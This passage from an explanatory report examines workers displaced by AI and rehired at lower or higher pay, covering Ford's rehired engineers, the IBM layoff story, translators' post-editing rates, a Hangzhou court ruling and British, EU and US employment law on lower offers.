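The true share must be lower, because some of the 350 came from suppliers or had never left. Ford's rehiring does not seem exceptional compared with the 5.3% in Visier's layoff records, though the comparison is rough.

### The quality ranking and the cost of recalls

JD Power (2026) ranked Ford first among mass-market brands, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles. That was 41 fewer than the year before, when Ford had been tenth. Other carmakers improved as well, and the industry average fell from 192 to 175. Ford therefore improved by

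41 − 17 = 24 problems per 100 vehicles

more than the industry as a whole.

TTNews credits the "old hands" for Ford's rise, but over the same period the company also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing. It merged those departments in 2023 and later began involving suppliers earlier in vehicle design. Ford says the largest improvement was in infotainment (the screen, audio and phone connections) and came from better software. Ford hired the veterans into vehicle engineering, under an executive responsible for hardware, so they probably had less to do with that improvement.

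JD Power's survey is also a limited test of engineering. It covers only the first 90 days of ownership, so a connector that fails after three winters would not affect the score. Owners can report features that annoy them as well as ones that break, and cupholders contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement in 2026.

Recalls are a better measure of such failures, and Ford's record is still poor. By late June it had issued 51 recalls in 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles, according to The Next Web. This was more than double the number from any other manufacturer. By July 2025 Ford had issued 90 recalls that year, a record for any carmaker. The number of recalls was therefore falling, though Rosenholtz notes that the 2026 recalls might cover more vehicles.

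Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator". Most of them concern vehicles that Ford designed before the veterans arrived, and design reviews cannot fix vehicles already sold. He expected recalls to fall as newer vehicles replaced older ones but would not give a date. It will take several years to find out whether he is right.

Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg. In June 2026, chief executive Jim Farley said that falling warranty and recall costs were worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" to the company. Rosenholtz presents the remark as a measure of what the rehired engineers had contributed. In the fuller quotation that Rogelberg gives, Farley was talking about the savings in general and did not say how much came from the engineers.

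News reports also disagree with Ford about a $1 billion figure. In its second-quarter results, Ford (2026) describes an effort to cut warranty and material costs by $1 billion in 2026. TTNews and Rogelberg instead write that Ford expected those costs to total about $1 billion or more that year. Ford's version is much more plausible, since the company had recently spent $4.8 billion a year on recalls alone.

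In October, Morningstar analyst Whiston (2026) said in *Ford Earnings* that Ford was controlling its material and warranty costs well. The savings were hard to see in Ford's profits because raw materials had become more expensive, adding about $2.5 billion to its costs for the year by Whiston's estimate. Ford's adjusted operating profit rose only 2.8% in the third quarter.

### What Ford pays the veterans

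Ford does not appear to have disclosed what it pays any of the 350, or how the returning engineers' salaries compare with what they earned before. The case is therefore not evidence that rehired workers come back for less money or for more.

An illustration shows that Ford could at least afford to be generous. Suppose each veteran costs the company $200,000 a year, including benefits. The annual cost would be

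350 × $200,000 = $70 million.

If Ford paid them 25% more than that, it would spend an extra $17.5 million a year. Ford put the cost of a single 2025 recall, of nearly 700,000 crossover vehicles, at about $570 million. That is about what all 350 engineers would cost over eight years at the assumed rate, without the 25% increase. Engineers who prevented one such recall would be worth hiring even at a much higher salary, though Ford would not pay more than it needed to.

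The engineers' jobs may not be permanent. Rosenholtz argues that Ford brought them back temporarily to train their replacements, since part of their work is to improve the AI tools. Farley has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. But Ford has not said that the jobs are temporary, and new vehicles will keep bringing new design problems. The engineers' bargaining position will probably weaken if the tools learn most of what the engineers know.

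### How a forecast about IBM became 8,000 dismissals

Even less evidence supports the IBM story. In the version that spread online, IBM fired about 8,000 people, gave their work to AI, found that it still needed humans, and hired about as many people as it had fired.

The number probably comes from an interview that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave Bloomberg in May 2023. He said IBM would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs, such as those in human resources. About 26,000 people at the company worked in roles that did not involve customers, and he could imagine AI and automation replacing 30% of them over five years:

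26,000 × 0.30 = 7,800 jobs.

Krishna was describing what might happen by 2028. He did not announce 7,800 layoffs, and part of any reduction would have come from leaving jobs empty when people resigned or retired. The first half of the online story is his forecast with 7,800 rounded up to 8,000 and put in the past tense.

The second half seems to come from a later interview. In May 2025 Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that AI had replaced the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees. He added that IBM's total employment had risen because the savings let it invest in other areas, including programmers and salespeople. That growth is not evidence of rehiring, since a payroll clerk whose job disappears is unlikely to return as a programmer, and Krishna did not say that anyone had.

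If "a couple of hundred" means 200, then after two of the five years AI had replaced

200 ÷ 7,800 ≈ 2.6%

of the jobs in Krishna's forecast. The number may have risen since, as AI systems have improved. IBM has also laid people off for other reasons, and some of them may have come back later. Neither possibility turns the forecast into 8,000 dismissals followed by 8,000 rehires.

IBM's software for human resources, AskHR, does answer a very large share of employees' questions. Illingworth, citing IBM, puts it at 94%, with the remaining 6% going to people because they are complex and need human judgement. As with Klarna's chatbot, the questions that remain can take people much longer, so IBM may need far more than 6% of its former human resources staff. Suppose employees ask 100 questions. The 94 simple ones would take a person three minutes each, or 282 minutes in total, and the 6 complex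 ones take an hour each, or 360 minutes. People would then still be doing

360 ÷ (282 + 360) ≈ 56%

of the original work. Employees may also ask software things that they would never have bothered a colleague with, which would raise the 94% without replacing anybody's work.

Illingworth counts IBM as one of three companies that had to reverse course, alongside Ford and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The evidence is that Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's chief human resources officer, announced in February 2026 that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. She said it was hiring "for all these jobs that we're being told AI can do".

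IBM's plan to triple entry-level hiring is notable for a company that sells AI, but it does not show that IBM was undoing earlier cuts. The new positions would count as refilled jobs only if IBM had previously cut the same work. They are even less likely to be rehires, because entry-level jobs mostly go to people at the start of their careers. The size of the plan is also uncertain, because IBM does not appear to have published the starting figure. Tripling could mean going from 500 recruits a year to 1,500, or from 3,000 to 9,000.

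### Seniority and the wage bill

IBM's plan suggests that an employer can spend less on refilled jobs by hiring less experienced people, without cutting anyone's salary. The headlines about lower pay leave out this possibility. There is no evidence that IBM is replacing senior staff this way, but other employers could.

In a made-up team of ten, six senior staff earn $120,000 each and four junior staff earn $60,000 each. The employer dismisses three of the senior staff, says AI will do their work, and a year later decides it needs ten people after all. The table compares three ways to fill the empty jobs.

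| Made-up team | Senior salaries | Junior salaries | Wage bill | Average salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 6 × $120,000 | 4 × $60,000 | $960,000 | $96,000 |
| Three juniors fill the jobs | 3 × $120,000 | 7 × $60,000 | $780,000 | $78,000 |
| The three seniors return on 10% less | 3 × $120,000 and 3 × $108,000 | 4 × $60,000 | $924,000 | $92,400 |
| The three seniors return on 10% more | 3 × $120,000 and 3 × $132,000 | 4 × $60,000 | $996,000 | $99,600 |

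If juniors fill the three senior jobs, the wage bill is 19% lower than before, although everyone who stayed earns the same and the juniors receive the normal junior rate. If the three senior employees return on 10% less, the wage bill falls by only about 4%. The average salary therefore drops most when juniors are hired, even though nobody has taken a pay cut.

This makes company-wide pay data a poor test of the claim that people return for less money. A researcher who saw the average salary fall from $96,000 to $78,000 might conclude that rehired workers had been forced to take large pay cuts, when nobody had been rehired. To avoid that mistake, the researcher would have to track individual workers, as Visier did. The junior hires would still count towards Forrester's forecast of jobs returning at lower wages.

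Whether hiring juniors saves the employer money depends on how well they do the work. The juniors cost $180,000 a year less than the three people they replace. If the remaining senior staff spend a tenth of their time helping them, that time costs $36,000 and the saving falls to $144,000, which one expensive mistake could cancel out.

A beginner with good software can probably answer questions about holiday entitlement, and a wrong answer is usually easy to correct. Ford had much more to lose if an engineer overlooked a weak part it was about to install in 700,000 vehicles. It also wanted the veterans to teach its younger engineers, which more juniors could not have done.

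## Translators and writers: the work returns as editing at lower rates

Freelance translation is one of the few occupations with published rates that show whether work comes back at lower pay. Clients that once paid a translator for a whole text now often have software translate it, then pay a translator less per word to correct the result. Translators call this post-editing. Copywriters do similar work on chatbot drafts, but comparable rates for them are much harder to find.

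Translators fit The Next Web's headline better than the engineers at Ford or the recruits at IBM, because the same person can end up working on the same kind of text for less per word. Freelancers are not employees, however, so they cannot strictly be called rehires.

### How post-editing works

Suppose a Belgian manufacturer needs a 10,000-word pump manual translated from English into French. Its translation agency used to pay a freelancer by the English word to translate such manuals. With post-editing, the agency first runs the manual through machine translation software, which takes minutes, then sends the freelancer the English text with the French output beside it. The freelancer compares the two sentence by sentence, corrects wrong terms, restores anything the software left out and rewrites clumsy passages.

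*Machine translators vs. human translators*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes clients who expect translators to edit machine translations "for a fraction of the price of a normal translation". In many cases, the corrections also help train the software.

Agencies mostly pay for post-editing by the word, though some pay by the hour. The two are linked by the speed that the agency expects. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union* reports one translator's advice from 2021 to find out that speed first and work backwards to a quote. If the agency expects 600 words an hour and the translator wants €36 an hour, the rate should be

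€36 ÷ 600 = €0.06 a word.

Using machine translation does not always mean accepting a lower rate. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* covered 654 freelancers, who used machine translation in 54% of their work. Clients had machine-translated the text beforehand in only 24% of projects. Many freelancers use the software on their own initiative, and if they still charge the full rate, they benefit from working faster.

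### What agencies pay

In *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium between June and August 2024. The table shows the median rates that agencies paid per word of the original text.

| Language pair | Translation | Post-editing | Difference | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | €0.09 | €0.05 | −44% | 12 and 12 |
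| Dutch to French | €0.09 | €0.06 | −33% | 25 and 10 |
| English to Dutch | €0.09 | €0.05 | −44% | 8 and 5 |
| French to Dutch | €0.09 | €0.05 | −44% | 12 and 5 |

The groups are small, and the translators who gave a post-editing rate were not necessarily the ones who gave a translation rate. The table compares the prices of two services in the same year and does not show how anyone's pay changed over time.

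Agencies often cut rates further for sentences that resemble earlier translations stored in the translator's software. These discounts applied to 80% of the agency post-editing work in the survey. Some translators said agencies expected them to post-edit certain passages for free.

Most respondents who had a view thought an hourly rate was the fairest way to pay for post-editing. With a rate per word, the translator earns less per hour when the machine's output is poor, because the corrections take longer and the fee stays the same. Only 21% of those who post-edited for agencies were satisfied with their income from it, compared with 33% of those who translated for agencies.

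GTS Translation, an agency, found smaller discounts in its 2025 survey of hundreds of translators, according to tcworld's *The state of machine translation post editing*. About half said they gave no discount for post-editing, and most of the others took 10–30% off. The results may differ because Girletti and Lefer asked for the rates that actual clients paid, while the GTS survey counts translators as giving no discount even if they insist on the full rate and lose the job to someone cheaper.

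### A 10,000-word job at both rates

At the English-to-French medians, the freelancer would earn €900 for translating the pump manual and €500 for post-editing it. To earn as much per hour, the freelancer must therefore work

€900 ÷ €500 = 1.8 times as fast.

The medians appear in whole cents, so the true figure could be between about 1.5 and 2.1. Girletti and Lefer did not measure working speeds, so the table uses an assumed speed of 400 words an hour for translating from scratch, including research and checking, and three possible speeds for post-editing.

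| Work | Words an hour | Hours | Fee | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from scratch | 400 | 25 | €900 | €36 |
| Post-editing, poor output | 500 | 20 | €500 | €25 |
| Post-editing, break-even | 720 | 13.9 | €500 | €36 |
| Post-editing, good output | 1,000 | 10 | €500 | €50 |

If the machine translation is poor, the freelancer saves five hours but earns €11 less an hour. Post-editing pays considerably better than translating when the machine translation is good. If the agency refuses to pay for 1,000 words because they match an earlier translation, the fee falls to €450 and the break-even speed rises to 800 words an hour.

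A realistic speed depends on the person, the languages and the text. *Time Is Effort* (2025) reviews studies from around 2010 that found post-editing made translators more productive, and machine translation has improved enormously since then. In *QE4PE* (2025), an experiment with professional post-editors, the fastest translators into Dutch worked through more than 300 characters a minute, or roughly 3,000 words an hour, but that speed was exceptional even in the experiment. Highlighting words that might be wrong helped translators into Italian work faster but made little difference to those translating into Dutch.

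The Belgian hourly rates suggest how fast agencies expect translators to work. For English to French, the median was €32 an hour for translation and €25 for post-editing. If agencies meant these to match their rates per word, they expected about 356 words an hour for translation and 500 for post-editing, which is 1.4 times as fast and well short of 1.8. This is very weak evidence, because just four translators gave an hourly rate for translation and two gave one for post-editing.

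Working faster also makes up for a lower rate only if there is enough work. At 1,000 words an hour, the freelancer finishes the manual with 15 hours to spare. Another 8,000 words at the same rate would bring the total to €900 after 18 hours instead of 25. If no other work arrives, the freelancer earns more per hour but takes home 44% less.

### Translators who now edit

The closest documented case to a translator being replaced by AI and rehired as an editor comes from Financial Times interviews, which AI Directory's *ai tools changing translation work cutting demand for humans* summarises. A subtitle translator said that a major agency used to pay about $5 per minute of video, but cut the rate by 70%, to $1.50, when it switched to post-editing, in which translators correct machine translations. The agency did not dismiss and rehire the translator.

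To earn the same per hour, this translator would have to work 3.3 times as fast. If they used to spend ten minutes on each minute of video and earned $30 an hour, they would now have to spend only three. Watching the video takes one of those minutes, which leaves two to check and correct the subtitles.

Some translators turn such offers down. Feedbagel's *AI Translation Tools Disrupt Human Translators' Livelihoods as Work Dries Up* describes a man who lost about 70% of his income when his translation work for the European Union dried up. Most of the work now available to him is polishing machine translations, and he refuses it on principle because it helps train the software. Surveys of post-editing rates leave out translators who, like him, refuse the work.

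The volume of work can affect translators' incomes more than the rate does. In July 2026 translators compared their incomes under a poll on ProZ, an online forum and marketplace for the profession. One, who works from English into French, had a 2025 turnover at the lower end of his usual range, but his monthly translation income had fallen by 67–75% since January. Switching entirely to post-editing at the Belgian rates would have cut his income by only 44%, so he probably had far fewer words to work on as well. Another translator's income had more than halved, and most of the requests were for post-editing. People with bad news may be more likely to post, so these accounts do not show what is typical.

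*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports on one of the few surveys to ask translators whether clients come back after trying AI. The survey ran in November and December 2025 with the help of Quebec's professional association. Respondents commonly said that they had lost work and that what remained was shifting towards post-editing. Reports of clients returning after a bad experience with AI were more mixed, and many respondents were unsure. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were thinking of it.

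### Copywriters and AI drafts

The steps are much the same for copywriters. Suppose an online shop used to pay a writer $300 for an article about hiking boots, which took five hours to research and write. Now an employee asks a chatbot for a draft and hires the writer to correct it. The writer checks the claims, cuts repetition, adds details the chatbot could not know and makes the article sound like the shop's others.

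An early experiment gives an idea of the time this might save. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) summarises the 2023 study, in which ChatGPT cut the time that college-educated professionals needed for writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality by 18%. On that basis the boots article would take three hours. The writer earned $60 an hour before, so the shop could lower the fee to

3 × $60 = $180

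without reducing hourly pay. If it offered $120, the writer would earn $40 an hour.

In one respect, the experiment overstates how much time AI saves, because its participants used ChatGPT as they liked, while a writer who receives a finished draft has to check facts that came from someone else's prompt. But chatbots now write far better than they did in 2023, so a good draft may need less than three hours.

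### Freelance earnings and demand since ChatGPT

Researchers have studied freelance platforms closely because clients there can change what they order from one week to the next. The best-known results cover the first months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and are now history. Hui and colleagues compared freelancers in occupations exposed to generative AI with others, before and after the release. Exposed writing freelancers got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5% less a month, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports. Earnings per job therefore fell by about 3%:

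0.95 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.97.

Lower earnings could mean lower rates, smaller jobs or both. Experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than others and may have done worse, according to the summary in *From Producing to Validating* (2026).

Another early study, by Demirci and colleagues, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for easily automated writing and coding work had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a finding by Teutloff and colleagues that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. These are the easiest to hand to a chatbot because the client has little to explain or check.

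More recent data suggest that the decline in writing work continued. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared job posts on the freelance platform Upwork with a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Their share of all posts then fell by about 31% in a year, from 1.84% to 1.27% in the first half of 2026. Content writing made up more than 14% of the ChatGPT conversations. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in how people see AI's effect on freelancers, but this result doesn't make either company look good.

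Chin and colleagues also compared prices for AI-related jobs, which include improving AI output but also much other work, such as building chatbots. Clients offered fixed budgets about 52% higher for AI-related jobs than for other jobs in the same kind of work and the same month, but hourly rates only about 1.5% higher. Freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore seem to reflect larger projects more than higher hourly pay.

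This is some evidence that working with AI does not always mean a lower hourly rate. It is weak evidence about the pay of people who correct AI drafts, because the figures group them with people who build AI systems or edit AI-generated video. Earlier Upwork research, which Chin and colleagues cite, found that small tasks done with AI were becoming more common and paid less, while demand was growing for complex services that include reviewing and correcting AI output. A writer's pay may depend a good deal on whether the client wants a quick edit or someone to take responsibility for the result.

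### Agencies and specialists

Agencies view AI more favourably than freelancers do. Up to half of the language companies that had introduced AI themselves told ELIS Research that it had helped them, through greater efficiency, lower costs or new services. Another 28% saw no significant effect. Agencies also argue that a lower rate per word is fair because post-editing is quicker, and the example above shows that they can be right.

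The survey shows little sign that agencies profited at translators' expense. Their gross margin on translation stayed at 38%, and it should have risen if they had paid freelancers much less while charging clients the same. The savings from post-editing probably went largely to clients, who either demanded lower prices or translated texts themselves. Half of the companies reported lower revenue in 2024, by 19% on average. Most of them were small, and larger international companies seem to have suffered less.

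GTS Translation reports that legal and medical translators are more resilient to pressure on prices than other translators. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* (Lesznyák, 2026) cites interviews with experts at the expensive end of the market, who used much less machine translation and post-editing than the researchers had expected. A mistake in a contract or a drug leaflet can cost far more than the translation, so clients have less reason to economise on such work.

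But a specialist's earnings can fall even if the rate does not. In Ara Balears' *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession*, a translator who works for Swiss government agencies, charities and companies says that the easy texts now go to machines and only the difficult ones reach him. Suppose a specialist charges €0.12 a word and translates 500 words an hour of easy text or 300 of difficult text. With equal numbers of easy and difficult words, 1,000 words take 2 hours 40 minutes and bring in €45 an hour. With only difficult texts, the specialist earns

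300 × €0.12 = €36 an hour,

which is 20% less at an unchanged rate.

Inflation has a similar effect. *Freelance Translator Rates*, a British report based on a 2023 survey, found that many translators did not raise their rates regularly because they feared losing clients.

### How far this applies to employees

A client can lower a freelancer's rate from one job to the next. The client owes no notice or severance pay, and the freelancer can only accept, bargain or look elsewhere. *From Producing to Validating* describes gig workers as "displaced and unprotected at once". An employer usually can't cut an employee's contracted salary so easily.

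A salary also changes who gains from faster work. If an in-house translator starts to post-edit 1.8 times as fast, the monthly salary stays the same and the employer gets the additional output. If the machine's output is poor, the employer bears the cost of the lost time. The danger for employees is that the employer needs fewer of them. A department of ten translators with no additional work could then manage with

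10 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 5.6 people.

Employment figures suggest that demand for translators has begun to weaken. In the ELIS survey, 39% of language companies reported lower staffing levels and 11% higher. Canada's Translation Bureau, the main employer of the country's translators, plans to cut its workforce by 25% by 2030, according to Bowker and Rodrigues. In *Translation in the Age of AI*, Manning (2026) cites an estimate by the Oxford economist Carl Frey that about 28,000 more translation jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Chin and colleagues also cite recent research in which AI affected hiring and employment more strongly than wages.

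In-house translators may have some time to adapt. Bowker and Rodrigues note that a company may cut outsourced work first, and that its own translators may be able to move into new roles, such as preparing data for translation software.

The freelance pattern affects employees when an employer cuts their jobs and later buys the same work from freelancers, much as Klarna sought freelancers for its flexible customer service jobs. For example, a company could cut an in-house copywriter's $60,000 job, then offer the same person $40 an hour to correct AI drafts. The old salary works out to about $29 an hour over a full-time year of 2,080 paid hours, so the new hourly rate is higher. But the copywriter would need 1,500 hours of paid editing a year to match the old salary, before paying for holidays, insurance and the time between jobs.

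## A Chinese pay-cut case and the law in other countries

Unlike a freelancer, an employee who refuses a pay cut may be able to challenge the employer in court. In Hangzhou, a technology hub in eastern China, a worker won his case against a company that gave his tasks to AI, offered him another job at much lower pay and dismissed him when he refused.

The company proposed the pay cut before it dismissed him, and there is no report that he went back, so this was not a rehire. The ruling still matters for rehiring because a worker who gets a low offer from a former employer may want to know whether the dismissal was lawful.

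### Zhou's job and the lower offer

The court gave only the worker's surname, Zhou, and did not name the company. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that he joined in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor, earning 25,000 yuan a month, about $3,640. He matched users' questions with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and filtered out content that was illegal or violated privacy.

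In early 2025 the company proposed moving Zhou to a lower-level operational role at 15,000 yuan a month, a 40% pay cut, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. When he refused, the company ended his contract, citing restructuring and reduced staffing needs, and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation.

Zhou wanted more and went to arbitration, which in China normally comes before a labour lawsuit. During the proceedings he learned that the company considered his work redundant because AI could do it. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful. The company took the dispute to a district court in August 2025, lost, and appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which also sided with Zhou. Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers* (2026) reports that the court publicised the case on 28 April 2026 in a set of typical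 cases about AI companies and their workers.

The company had to pay 261,695 yuan (about $38,000), according to *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026), a post on the Chinese news portal Sina. It is unclear whether this was on top of the company's original offer. Information Age's *Tech worker replaced by AI wins court battle* calls it "further compensation", which would bring Zhou's total to 573,390 yuan if he also received the full offer. But the award is exactly 50,000 yuan less than the offer, which is two months of his old salary. Both figures may therefore come from the same calculation, with money he had already received deducted from the award.

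On either reading, the company did badly. The lower-paid post would have saved it 10,000 yuan a month, so the award was worth

261,695 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 26 months

of the saving it had wanted from the pay cut.

### Why AI did not justify the dismissal

China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in the objective circumstances behind it makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The company did not meet any of these conditions.

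The court found that replacing Zhou with AI was not a "major change", which typically means an event such as a merger or the company's relocation. Judge Shi Guoqiang concluded that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper. The court distinguished this reason from "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties" in its published explanation (quoted in WHRO, 2026).

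The company had also not shown that the contract was impossible to perform. It could have kept paying Zhou to check the AI's answers, even though it had found a cheaper way to check them.

Finally, the court held that the other post was not a reasonable reassignment because the pay was so much lower. There is no report that the court set a limit on pay cuts, so it is unclear whether a cut of 5% or 10% would have been acceptable. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, told Sixth Tone that she expects courts to ask whether employers negotiated fairly, without substantial pay cuts or demotions, and whether they met their obligations to train and reassign staff.

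Arbitrators in Beijing had already used similar reasoning in a case that the city's labour authority published in December 2025. They found that the employer of a map data collector surnamed Liu had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, and that it had shifted the risks of technological change onto its staff by dismissing him.

The Beijing arbitrators ruled against the employer even though they accepted that it was responding to competition. Competition can leave a company little choice. If every rival maps roads automatically at a tenth of the cost, a company that keeps its data collectors may go out of business. But the arbitrators' argument was mainly about who should bear the cost of new technology, and they thought it should be the company that expected to profit.

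This reasoning discourages AI washing, because a Chinese company that blames AI for layoffs weakens its legal defence. Showing that it was losing money would be a better defence. Vague language about restructuring did not protect Zhou's employer once the real reason became known.

Typical cases do not formally bind other Chinese courts, but judges use them as guidance. A Guangzhou court also ruled in 2024 for a graphic designer whose work had been replaced by image generators such as Midjourney. Even so, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) describes Chinese workers as vulnerable, because the country's leaders are promoting AI while the economy is sluggish.

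### Fire and rehire in Britain

Fire and rehire means dismissing workers to rehire them, or hire others, on worse terms. British employers can still do this in many cases. Bowery's *ERA reforms in depth* explains that the employee can claim unfair dismissal, but the employer has a defence if it had a "sound business reason" for the new terms. The employer must also follow a fair process. If it unreasonably ignores the official code of practice, a tribunal can increase compensation by up to 25%.

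The *Employment Rights Act 2025* will restrict the practice much more tightly. It will make a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason is either of the following:

- The employee refused a "restricted variation" of the contract. A pay cut is one, and so are changes to pensions or working hours and a reduction in holiday.
- The employer wanted to re-engage the employee, or employ someone else, to do substantially the same work on terms that include a restricted variation.

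The employee will not need a minimum length of service to bring such a claim. On 1 January 2027, the UK government will cut the minimum for ordinary unfair dismissal claims from two years to six months and remove the cap on compensatory awards, according to its *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026).

That April timetable also set January 2027 as the start date for the fire-and-rehire rules, but the government has since postponed them to March 2027. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026) confirmed the postponement on 22 October. The rules will apply in England, Scotland and Wales.

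An employer in serious financial trouble may still be able to cut pay this way. A private company must show that it needed the cut to deal with difficulties that threatened its ability to stay in business, and that it could not reasonably have avoided the cut. The Act requires both conditions, although Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* joins them with "or". A profitable company that wants to spend less on wages and more on AI would not qualify. If an employer meets both conditions, the tribunal must still consider whether the dismissal was fair, including how the employer consulted staff and what it offered them in return.

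The government plans to exclude most benefits in kind from the new rules, so an employer could probably withdraw private medical insurance without triggering them. This would be the case even if the employee lost as much as they would from a small pay cut.

The Act will also make it automatically unfair to dismiss employees and replace them with freelancers or agency workers who do substantially the same work, subject to a similar exception for financial trouble. The rule applies even if the freelancer is the person just dismissed, so a company that dismissed its copywriter in order to buy the same work from them by the hour would risk a claim. But the rule does not cover dismissals that result mainly from a fall in the amount of work, as Lewis Silkin's *What's in the Employment Rights Bill* points out.

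All these rules depend on why the employer dismissed the worker, so they work poorly when an employer honestly misjudged what AI could do. Suppose a travel company dismisses 30 booking agents because it expects a chatbot to replace them. Five months later customers are complaining, and the company advertises the jobs at 15% lower pay. It did not dismiss the agents to lower their pay, so under the Act's wording the dismissals would probably not be automatically unfair. The agents could still bring an ordinary claim, for example by arguing that the company had no sensible basis for its expectation or chose them unfairly.

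British law also gives employers more freedom to automate than the Hangzhou court did. An employer can make people redundant when it needs, or expects to need, fewer employees for a kind of work, even if that is because it chose to buy a machine. A British worker in Zhou's position would have a strong claim under the new rules if the company dismissed him for refusing the pay cut. The claim would be weaker if the company really needed fewer supervisors and had offered the lower-paid post as an alternative to redundancy.

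Bowery thinks employers will still be able to include clauses in new recruits' contracts that let them change the terms later, though there are limits on how they can use these clauses. A worker rehired on full pay could therefore sign away some protection against a future pay cut.

### The European directive on works councils

In its article on rehiring, The Next Web contrasts voluntary measures at American companies with a revised European directive that carries financial penalties. That directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025), concerns European works councils, which are bodies of employee representatives from different countries that a multinational's management must inform and consult. It does not stop employers from rehiring people on lower pay.

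The rules cover companies with at least 1,000 employees in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), including at least 150 in each of two member states, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. These companies do not automatically have a council. Management can start negotiations to set one up, and must do so if at least 100 employees or their representatives in two member states ask in writing.

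Once a council exists, management must give it enough information to assess a planned measure in depth. Its members can then give an opinion before management decides. If they do so within a reasonable time, the revised rules entitle them to a written response, with reasons, before the decision. Member states must introduce fines for companies that break these rules, and the fines must take turnover into account or deter companies to a similar degree.

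Management can listen to the council, explain why it disagrees and go ahead. Unions had wanted the right to block management decisions in court, but Kliemt (2025) reports that the final directive was considerably less ambitious. The dispute at Commonwealth Bank of Australia suggests that consultation can still influence an employer.

The directive could hardly have set pay anyway. Its legal basis is the EU treaty provision on informing and consulting workers, and the same article excludes pay from the powers it grants.

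The directive also applies only to transnational matters and excludes decisions about individual employees, so it doesn't create a general duty to consult about AI. If an insurer closes its claims desk in the Netherlands and moves the work to its office in Poland, the change affects staff in two member states and the insurer should consult the council. If the work goes to the Philippines and only the Dutch staff are affected, the directive may not apply. Some of the offshoring in Forrester's forecast could therefore fall outside it.

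Companies will not have to follow most of the new rules until 2 January 2029, according to Mondaq's *New Directive on European Works Councils*. The Next Web's article suggests an earlier start because it gives the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law, 1 January 2028. The revision will eventually cover hundreds of multinationals that have operated outside the system for three decades under older agreements, as Lewis Silkin's *Navigating the new European Works Council Directive* (2025) explains.

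Workers in the EU rely mainly on national law and collective agreements for protection against a pay cut. In Germany, for example, an employer can dismiss an employee and offer to continue the job on changed terms. If the Protection Against Dismissal Act applies, the employee can accept the offer provisionally, keep working and ask a court whether the change is justified.

### Lower offers in the United States

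American law has no general rule against offering a former employee lower pay than before. Most private-sector employees work without a fixed term, and employers can usually dismiss them for any reason the law does not specifically prohibit. If the job reopens, the employer can offer any wage that meets the legal minimum, unless another law or a contract prevents it.

Discrimination law is one such limit. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over at employers with at least 20 employees. A company may not offer a 55-year-old less than a 30-year-old because of age. A policy of offering less to everyone who used to have a high salary is harder to challenge, because the law treats salary and age as different things, even though older workers often earn more.

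A union contract can give much stronger protection. Many such contracts set the wage for each job and require the employer to recall laid-off workers in order of seniority. The employer then can't make a private deal below the agreed rate with someone desperate to return.

Severance agreements are more likely to help the employer. A worker may have waived the right to sue over the dismissal, or may have to repay some of the severance after returning early. Someone who received 26 weeks' severance and went back after 13 might owe half of it, which would make a lower salary even less attractive. But workers aged 40 or over cannot waive age claims that arise after signing, so they could still challenge a discriminatory offer made months later.

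Refusing the offer may also put the worker's unemployment benefits at risk. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 41-98* (1998) explains the federal minimum standards that states must follow in running these benefits. A state may not deny benefits to someone who refuses new work if the pay, hours or other conditions are substantially worse than those prevailing for similar work in the area. An offer from a former employer counts as new work.

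The federal test compares the offer with the local market. The old salary matters separately, when the state decides under its own law whether the job suits the worker's previous wage and skills. Someone who had been unusually well paid could therefore lose benefits for refusing a large pay cut, if the new wage was normal for the area and the state considered the job suitable.

States must consider health insurance, pensions, paid leave and job security as well as the wage. They must compare a temporary job with both permanent and other temporary jobs in the same occupation. If the worker objects to the conditions offered, the state must investigate before denying benefits.

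The federal guidance sets no percentage for "substantially" worse, but state decisions give some idea of what counts. *Suitable Work SW 500*, a guide from California's employment department (EDD), describes a claimant who refused a job paying more than 10% below the bottom of the local range. The appeals board ruled the job unsuitable. In a New York decision published by FindLaw, a claimant lost his benefits after he did not respond to a job offer at the prevailing wage for work he was qualified to do.

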